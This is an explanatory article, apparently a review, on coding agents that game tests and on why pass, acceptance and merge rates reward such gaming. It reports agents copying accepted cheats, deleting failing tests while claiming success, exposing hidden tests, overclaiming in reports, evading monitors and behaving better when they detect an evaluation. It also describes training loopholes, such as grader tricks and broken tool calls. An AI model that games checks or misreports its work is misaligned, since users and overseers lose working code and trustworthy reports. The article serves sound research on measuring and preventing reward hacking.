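| In a team, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the gamed code | 34% |

The second and fourth rows show that the sentence about acceptance, not the team, caused the first wave of gaming. The sentence plainly describes how most automated checks work. It does not permit gaming, and the instructions still prohibited it.

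Vaid gives two explanations for why gaming spreads. A label that marks a gamed patch as accepted may work as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The patch also shows agents how to pass a test that no correct code could pass. When the patch was marked accepted, 94% of agents copied its method, compared with 34% when it was marked rejected. The difference supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected patches supports the second.

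Models again varied a lot. After one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. After three, Luna's rate reached 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

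Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code and one agent always cheated. The share of agents that gamed the test on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents gamed it 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time if they didn't. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents gamed the test, so one cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task had a faulty test. The 94% is therefore the rate after somebody else has gamed a test and got away with it, and is weak evidence of how often that happens in the first place.

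### How hard researchers look

Rates also depend on how researchers search for gaming and what they divide by. Two audits of cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text, found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. In a later audit, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), who works for the security company Dreadnode, examined each of 1,518 runs by 22 models. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Telling models not to cheat, then using stricter wording with explicit penalties, lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under the stricter wording.

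Much of the gap between 0.3% and 37.1% may come from differences in the models and in what each audit counted as cheating. Part of it also comes from the denominators, because a rate per log divides by all runs, including failures, while a rate per pass divides only by successes. If an agent passes 20 of 100 tasks and games the tests on 5 of those 20, it has gamed 5% of its runs and 25% of its passes.

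The choice of how to count cheating can make a benchmark score useless. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World reports three estimates. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

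The estimates differ so much because few tasks are long enough to test such a model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, deciding whether a few runs were honest can change the estimate more than twentyfold. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, so OpenAI had some say in the wording, but the published finding is still unfavorable to the company.

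### Are newer models more honest?

Newer models usually game their tests less than older ones on the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 had lower rates than Sonnet 3.7 in ImpossibleBench, and on Gray Swan's tracker Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5. OpenAI's results have been less consistent. GPT-5 had the highest rate in ImpossibleBench in 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest in METR's tests in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest in Gray Swan's in December. The three tests differ too much to show a trend, but five months after METR's report OpenAI had a model that rarely cheated in an outside organization's scenarios.

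The gaming that remains may be more elaborate. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, reports that several sources have seen exploits involve more steps, and more complex ones.

A falling rate could also mean that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous researcher, describes a scenario built to tempt Claude Fable 5.2 into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

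Across peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, but the two tie on Gray Swan's tracker. On closer inspection, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had falsely described some of its solutions, and concluded that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The post covers a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

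Anthropic has measured the same tendency with tools that read a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These audits cover behaviour in general, not just coding. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say in which direction the awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can tell how well a low rate of gaming on a benchmark predicts behaviour in work that the model doesn't take for a test.

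### Gaming in ordinary use

There is no public figure for how often coding agents game tests in ordinary customer use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest. In this study by the AI research organisation Transluce, a language model judged 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for overselling, in which the agent makes its work look more finished or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens monitoring or review without permission.

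In a public collection of sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% severe monitor evasion. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. Zhang doesn't treat either figure as a rate of test gaming, but some of the cases would qualify. One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test that kept failing, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and told the user it had converted the tests.

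The percentages include only severe cases, which either were blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. A special case for the year 2024 in an ordinary session might not qualify. The percentages are also shares of sessions, and a session can contain many patches or none. The gap between the public collection and Transluce's own traffic suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what. Zhang warns against comparing models on this data, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

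Users also report incidents in public posts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 such reports of misbehaving AI agents, and a language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. These counts can't give a rate because the total number of agent sessions is unknown. They also leave out gamed patches that users mistook for genuine fixes.

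## Why can these numbers not tell a genuine fix from a gamed one?

Acceptance, merge and pass rates only count how often patches are accepted, get merged or pass tests. A gamed patch that its user mistakes for a genuine fix therefore raises these rates as much as a genuine fix would. Each of these events is evidence of a genuine fix only if it happens more often with genuine fixes than with gamed ones.

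### How much one event proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, gives the exact amount. If an agent produces four genuine fixes for every gamed one, the odds that any one of its fixes is genuine are 4 to 1. After an event such as a merge,

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio,

where

likelihood ratio = chance of the event for a genuine fix ÷ chance of the event for a gamed fix.

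Suppose the odds that a fix is genuine are 4:1 before review. If reviewers merge 90% of genuine fixes and 30% of gamed ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a merge raises the odds to 12:1. If they merge 60% of each, the ratio is 1, and a merge leaves the odds at 4:1.

When the agent can see the tests, the ratio of genuine fixes' pass rate to gamed fixes' is close to 1, because both kinds pass, as the leap-year patches did. Overly strict tests can push the ratio below 1. If they reject one genuine fix in ten but no gamed ones, it is 0.9, and a pass lowers the odds that a fix is genuine from 4 to 1 to 3.6 to 1. On tasks whose tests no genuine fix can pass, the ratio is 0.

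Held-out tests are better at distinguishing genuine fixes from gamed ones, as long as they stay hidden. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal METR's hidden tests.

These counts are much better at screening out code that visibly fails than at screening out gamed fixes. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and produces 560 genuine fixes, 140 gamed ones and 300 patches that fail the tests. Keeping only the patches that pass raises the share of genuine fixes from 56% to 80%, but the ratio of genuine to gamed fixes stays at four to one, because both kinds pass. Merges also screen out visible failures to some extent. Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed automatic check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%, so four failed checks roughly halve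 them.

### The agent that solves fewer tasks can win

Call the agent in the last example Y, and compare it with another invented agent, X, on the same 1,000 tasks.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 600 | 560 |
| Tasks gamed | 40 | 140 |
| Tasks failed | 360 | 300 |
| Pass rate | 64% | 70% |
| Share of passes that are gamed | 6% | 20% |

A buyer who goes by the pass rate chooses Y, and gets 40 fewer solved tasks and 100 more gamed fixes. The gamed fixes may do more harm than failures would, because somebody usually tries again when a test fails but not when the task seems finished.

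X solves 40 more tasks than Y and games 40, so Y has the higher pass rate once it games more than 80. If X's pass rate stays at 64%, Y's depends on the number of tasks it games as follows.

| Tasks that Y games | Y's pass rate | Agent with the higher pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | X, by 8 points |
| 40 | 60% | X, by 4 points |
| 80 | 64% | Tie |
| 140 | 70% | Y, by 6 points |

When X and Y tie, Y games 18% of the tasks it can't solve (80 of 440) and X games 10% (40 of 400). That fairly small difference in gaming is enough to hide X's lead of four percentage points in genuine fixes.

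Leads on real benchmarks can be smaller than that. *UTBoost* (2025), an audit of SWE-bench, reports that the top two agents on SWE-bench Verified scored 55% and 54.2%, a difference of four tasks out of 500. After adding tests and correcting how the benchmark read test results, *UTBoost* found 169 patches that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly counted as passing, and 11 of 45 agents changed rank. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests further, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. Wrong passes can therefore easily reorder a ranking, but these audits caught all kinds of faulty patches, including honest mistakes, so they don't show how much of the reordering is due to gaming.

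The same arithmetic applies to one product over time. If a company replaces Y with X, its pass rate falls from 70% to 64% while the number of solved tasks rises, so the better version looks worse on a chart of pass rates.

### Is gaming just noise?

If all agents gamed tests equally often, gaming would blur the scores without favouring any agent. Suppose X and Y each game 10% of the tasks they can't solve. X then passes 640 tasks and Y passes 604. X still leads, by 36 tasks instead of 40, and chance would typically shift that lead by only about 9 tasks.

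This holds in general. If every agent games a share h of the tasks it can't solve, an agent that solves a share s has a pass rate of

s + h(1 − s) = h + (1 − h)s.

The pass rate rises with s, so the ranking stays correct and the gaps only shrink by a factor of 1 − h.

But h differs greatly between models, as Gray Swan's scores show, and it also differs between tasks. Thaman found that OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts in 7.5% of runs on data-processing tasks and 14.5% on performance tasks. On harder versions of the tasks, o3's overall rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The other 12 models' rates rose too, though some of the increases were not significant on their own. Strong agents all solve the easy tasks, so their scores differ mainly on the hard ones, where gaming is most common.

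The effect of how reward hacks are counted also changes from one model generation to the next. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted reward hacks as failures and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted them as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

Subtracting a fixed amount from each model's score wouldn't solve this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text-based games with built-in loopholes and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it cheated in another. A larger sample wouldn't help either, because it averages out only random errors. If Y games more often than X, running ten times as many tasks makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

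### Three counts that share their evidence

A company could look at all three rates together, on the theory that a gamed fix is unlikely to get past a test, a user and a reviewer. If the three checks were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Suppose a genuine fix is twice as likely as a gamed one to pass each check, and there are four genuine fixes for every gamed one to begin with. Among fixes that passed all three checks, there would be 32 genuine fixes for every gamed one, so only 3% would be gamed.

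The ratios multiply like this only if each one is calculated among the fixes that have already passed the other checks. If the user accepts a patch because the agent reports that the tests pass, and the reviewer merges it because the tests pass, their decisions add almost no evidence beyond the tests. Their ratios are then close to 1, the odds stay close to 8 to 1, and about 11% of the fixes are gamed. The more heavily people rely on the tests, the less information the acceptance and merge counts add.

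GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes how an agent's pull request gets merged: "The tests passed. The code was clean. You merged it." It warns that some agents remove tests or skip checks to get the tests to pass.

Reviewers tend to see the test results first. Rahman and Roy (2018) studied 578,000 automated builds in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* and found that passing builds were more likely to draw new reviewers to a pull request. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) cites a finding that pull requests with successful builds were about 1.5 times as likely to be merged, and its own participants confirmed that test results can influence reviewers. It also cites research showing that discussion before a merge dropped considerably after projects adopted continuous integration. These studies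 predate coding agents and can't establish how much a passing result itself persuades reviewers, because better code also passes more often.

### What sways a reviewer

Experiments can separate the effect of a displayed result from the effect of the code itself by changing what people see while the code stays the same. The closest ones measured opinions about readability. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), a randomised, double-blind experiment, developers saw a score for how understandable a piece of code was and then rated it themselves, and the score had a large effect on their ratings. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) found that the wording of the task could also sway such ratings. A passing test result is more informative than a readability score, so reviewers have better reason to follow it, but neither experiment tested whether it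 leads them to approve faulty code.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model's programs before and after training that rewarded it for passing two simple tests. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to judge whether it solved a programming problem correctly, and could write and run their own tests. Wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote before the training, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of a student's tests. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs from before the training and 47.9% of those from after it.

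These figures limit how much an approval can prove. Even if the students had approved every correct program, they would have been only 3.4 times as likely to approve a correct program as a wrong one before the training (1 ÷ 0.296), and 2.1 times as likely after it (1 ÷ 0.479). The students hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The model is now very old and the problems were short puzzles, but developers still check code by running a few simple examples.

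Complicated code makes the problem worse. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed code with a proposed revision that was either correct or incorrect. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as written by AI or by a human had no statistically supported effect.

Reviewers say they are more careful than this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents put more weight on their own reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving an AI-written pull request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which also surveyed 239 practitioners, found that they wanted validation beyond automated tests. Careful review can help, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* notes that its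 results are self-reported, and that experiments on how summaries and human-validated tests affect approval have yet to be done.

Such care may be uncommon, since most of the agents' pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* had no recorded human review. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that reviewers who do read a change tend to look at the main code before the tests. If an agent has edited a test to make it pass, they will probably see that edit last.

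AI reviewers are also easy to sway. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues gave AI judges tools to check an agent's work, along with a false note about the result from a supposed authority. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even when the judge had collected decisive evidence against it. The tasks weren't specifically code reviews, but an agent's confident summary could plausibly have a similar effect on an AI reviewer.

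### What the agent reports

Users often decide whether to accept an agent's work by reading its final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one example, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the work to the wrong place. The tests really had passed, so checking them would not have revealed the mistake. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

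An agent's false claim of success could be an honest mistake, but the user sees the same confident report either way. Admissions of failure seem to be more reliable. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it.

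Some models give misleading reports of their work more often than others. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In those runs, the final response claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap 59% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 96% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. If users accept work because of such reports, an acceptance rate will favour the models that overclaim most, just as a pass rate favours those that game the most tests.

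There is some evidence that reviewers notice false descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 agent pull requests and found 406 whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, most often by claiming changes that the agent had not made. Projects merged 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the others. The others were about 2.8 times as likely to be merged, so a merge is some evidence that the description is true. The comparison is observational, and the mismatched requests may have had other faults that made reviewers less likely to accept them.

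A reviewer can catch a mismatch like this by comparing the description with the code, but a gamed patch can have an accurate description. If an agent adds the special case for 2024 and writes "corrects the number of days in February 2024", the description matches the code and the test passes. Projects also merged about 115 of the 406 pull requests that had a bad mismatch.

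## What happens when a model is trained to raise these numbers?

Gamed fixes make comparisons of agents by pass rate less accurate. If a company uses passing tests as a training reward, gamed fixes also change the model, because training reinforces a patch that returns 29 days for February only in 2024 as strongly as one that implements the full leap-year rule.

Training a model to pass tests can make it game them more often when gamed attempts pass more reliably than honest ones. Suppose a model games the tests in 1% of its attempts, and that gamed attempts pass 95% of the time and honest ones 50%. If each round of training changes the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate, the odds that an attempt is gamed grow by a factor of 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.5) per round.

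| Rounds of training | Attempts that are gamed | Pass rate | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12% | 55% | 44% |
| 8 | 63% | 78% | 18% |
| 12 | 96% | 93% | 2% |

After four rounds the pass rate has risen by five points, and a company that watched only that number would think the model had improved. The example leaves out that training also improves honest attempts. On tasks where honest attempts pass more than 95% of the time, training would make gaming rarer, so the reward favours gaming mainly on tasks the model can't yet solve reliably.

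Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general formula for how a habit spreads during training:

change in the habit's average level = Cov(ω, s).

Here s measures how strongly an output shows the habit, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to be high together. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait. The full equation has a second term, which is zero if a given output always shows the habit to the same degree. In the first round of the example, ω is 1.88 for gamed attempts and 0.99 for honest ones, so the share of gamed attempts rises from 1% to 1.9%.

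The formula doesn't depend on what the reward's designer wanted, so training can also reinforce habits that the reward doesn't measure. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. When these suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Following suggestions had been correlated with answering correctly, so training reinforced both.

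A habit that never appears can't spread, because s is then the same for every output. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using how common each behaviour is before training, and how much the reward favours it, to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model. Across 318 training runs, the predicted and actual gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79.

### Goodhart's law

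The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975. For example, universities rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and improve their ratings. Optimising for a measure can cause this problem even without training. In SpecBench, agents that searched for longer passed more visible tests without closing the gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests.

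Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a way of behaving a policy and write J(π) for the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy reward and the true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour raises it and lowers the true reward. The pass rate is hackable in this sense, because the invented agent Y had a higher pass rate than agent X but solved fewer tasks.

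Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

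That holds only if the robot does the same thing every day. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. It earns 0.9 a day from the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Another robot cleans only the attic, every day, and earns 1 while being worth 1. The proxy reward is higher for the robot that does about half the work. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can include chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, so an agent can always give up a little of the proxy for more of something the proxy undervalues. Language models normally choose their outputs partly at random, so this result is the relevant one for coding agents.

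The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training process would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and show that any finite set of policies has proxies that are unhackable without being trivial. But such moves do happen in practice. The paper cites an experiment with hand-built proxies in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

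*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some starting policy. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy does worse on the true reward than the starting one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition of reward hacking as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The model in the table counts as reward hacking under it, since it went from solving half its tasks to solving 2%. A model that learned to game a few tasks while solving more of the others would not, though its users might still be worse off on the gamed tasks.

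### Training on what users do

Cursor trains on users' responses, first with Tab and now with Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day. Cursor uses real sessions because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating a programmer's computer.

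In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor gave no baseline rates or margins of error, and didn't say how long an edit had to remain in the code to count. If the 2.28% rise is a relative change and 700 of every 1,000 edits persisted before, 716 would persist afterwards. These small improvements show that users were slightly happier with the edits, which could be because the code was better or because its faults were harder to see.

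Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad reward without writing code. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

A simplified reward shows why breaking calls raised the model's average reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and an example with a broken call is discarded, which amounts to earning 0. On a task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so breaking the call is better, as it is on any task where the model succeeds less than half the time. Breaking calls would also raise the measured success rate. If the model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and breaks the call on 20 of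 the 40 it would have failed, its success rate rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), though it completes no more tasks.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the simplified reward, a broken call would then earn −1, which is less than the expected reward for a genuine attempt with any chance of success.

The second loophole was harder to close. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk, the reward never discouraged Composer from asking instead of editing, however often it did so. Cursor said that without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. It noticed the problem by monitoring the model and changed the reward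 to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

An agent can raise its persistence rate, the share of its edits that users keep, by asking too many questions. Suppose it edits code in 90 of 100 sessions and users keep 63 of those edits (70%). If it asks questions in the riskier sessions and edits in only 50, users might keep 42 (84%). The rate is 14 points higher, but users get 21 fewer useful edits. Cursor couldn't fix this by penalising every question, as it had with broken calls, because it had to decide how much asking was too much.

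Cursor has also had to correct habits that its rewards encouraged by accident when it trained Composer in simulation. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward covers the code's correctness, concision and engineering practice, with further rewards for style and communication. During training, the model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal when it had other tools. Cursor monitored it for such habits and occasionally added rewards to counter them.

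### Training on tests

Tests give a clearer reward than users do, but a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed this in an experiment at Meta, described in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four small open models (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder) for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming contest problems.

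The reward came from a "leaky" grader, which ran the model's code inside the same testing program that checked it. A submission could pass without correct code by quitting early, returning an object that counted as equal to anything, or adding a settings file that made the testing program report failures as passes. Passing earned four of the five possible points, and formatting the reasoning correctly earned the fifth. Hu and colleagues also audited the models with a strict grader, which called the function in a separate process and compared its output with the expected answer as text. The strict grader had no effect on training.

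In the first version of the experiment, the instructions described the three loopholes. For all four models, the leaky pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Hu and colleagues also varied the instructions, from asking the model to game the tests to forbidding it. Forbidding gaming delayed it and reduced it modestly, but did not prevent it. Models were also less open about gaming when the instructions forbade it. The larger Qwen model openly described the trick in its reasoning for 98% of its gamed submissions when the instructions invited gaming, but for about 1% when they forbade it.

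In the second version, the models had already trained on invented documents containing facts about the testing environment, and the instructions didn't mention gaming. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict one for all four models. The two Qwen models sometimes passed the strict grader too, but mostly by hard-coding answers to the tests. The strict grader blocked the three known tricks but used the same test inputs, so it would have passed a function that returns 29 only for 2024.

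The experiment favoured gaming because the problems were so hard for these models that honest work earned almost nothing, and because the researchers had supplied the models with knowledge of how to cheat. Other attempts to produce gaming through training have been less successful. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training a model with an insecure grader. The gap between the insecure grader's rewards and a secure grader's grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and the researchers could not get high rates of gaming in any run they could feasibly study. Some of the gap came from honest but buggy code that the insecure grader's tests missed. The two results are compatible, because training can reinforce gaming only once a model has tried it.

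Agents try to take shortcuts in training pipelines built for practical use. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes one such pipeline for coding agents and reports how often they took shortcuts before the developers added defences.

| Shortcut | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's history, which can contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Collapse the history into a single entry while the agent works |
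| Downloading the reference fix | 1.9% | Block outside network access |
| Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |

The grader also made errors that the agent did not cause. In 2.5% of cases it applied the reference fix itself, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work.

Training tests can also reject correct fixes, which discourages models from making some of them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 55% of the tasks its researchers judged in *SWE-Gym*, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, had a test that did so. Dropping tasks with very high or very low pass rates doesn't solve this, because models learn from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, and the remaining errors are on tasks where attempts do differ. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points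 higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the originals, while filtering by pass rate gave no such gain.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate shortcuts that Cursor found while training a later model. In one kind of training task, an agent removes a feature from a working project, and Composer has to rebuild it and is rewarded when the project's tests pass. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type-checking tool and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's name and inputs. In another, it worked backward from compiled Java code to reconstruct another developer's interface. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools and did not say how common they were.

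The rebuilt feature may have worked perfectly in both cases. A programmer who had lost a function could reasonably do the same, so calling the patches gamed fixes would be too harsh. But Composer bypassed an exercise meant to teach it to write the feature, and training rewarded it for searching for remnants instead. Real projects seldom contain remnants of the code customers want written.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell that a task is simulated. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and then try tricks to earn a better reward. Cursor therefore tries to make its simulations as realistic as possible. Another vendor, Cognition, hardens its training tasks to prevent reward hacking, according to Pan, Baronio and colleagues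 (2026) in *SWE-1.7*.

Developers can also audit passes during training and change the reward when they find a gamed one. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares two penalties when the grader could wrongly pass answers that defined their own tests. When researchers audited every pass with a strict check and gave gamed passes the same reward as failures, between 1.4% and 21% of answers were still gamed at the end of training, depending on the run. When they set the reward for a gamed pass as far below a failure as a real pass was above it (for example, −1 if a real pass earns 1 and a failure 0), gaming disappeared in all three runs.

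Under the first penalty, a gamed attempt that gets caught earns the same as an honest failure, so training doesn't discourage gaming on problems the model would fail anyway. The second penalty makes gaming score worse than failing, much as Cursor's fix did for broken tool calls, but it works only if the strict check can distinguish gaming from honest failure.

### Do real users punish gaming?

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk when a company trains on real use, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they also think it is harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". Each attempted hack then becomes something like a bug report, which Cursor can use to improve its training.

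They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the reward does capture what users want. Neither of their two examples shows users catching the problem. Cursor discarded the training examples in which Composer broke its tool calls, so any dissatisfaction with them couldn't affect training. Cursor found the other problem, too many clarifying questions, by monitoring the model.

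The argument can still be right about faulty code that users notice. To see when, suppose the model earns 1 if the user keeps an edit and −1 if the user rejects it. An honest attempt succeeds with probability h, and users notice every honest failure. They notice a gamed fix with probability q, before the reward is settled. The average rewards are

honest attempt: h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1,

gamed fix: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

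Gaming earns more reward than honest attempts when q, the chance that a gamed fix is noticed, is less than 1 − h, where h is the success rate of honest attempts. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, users need to notice only one gamed fix in ten to remove the advantage of gaming, but if honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, users need to notice seven in ten. A grader that never notices has q = 0, so gaming earns more reward on every task that the model sometimes fails. Users are therefore better than a leaky grader, as Cursor says, but they offer the least protection on hard tasks, where their checking is also likely to be weakest.

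If the reward fell by 3 instead of 1 when a user caught a gamed fix, the threshold would be half as high. At h = 30%, users would then need to notice only 35% of gamed fixes. But the reward would have to distinguish users who caught the agent cheating from those who were merely disappointed, and Cursor has not said whether its reward does.

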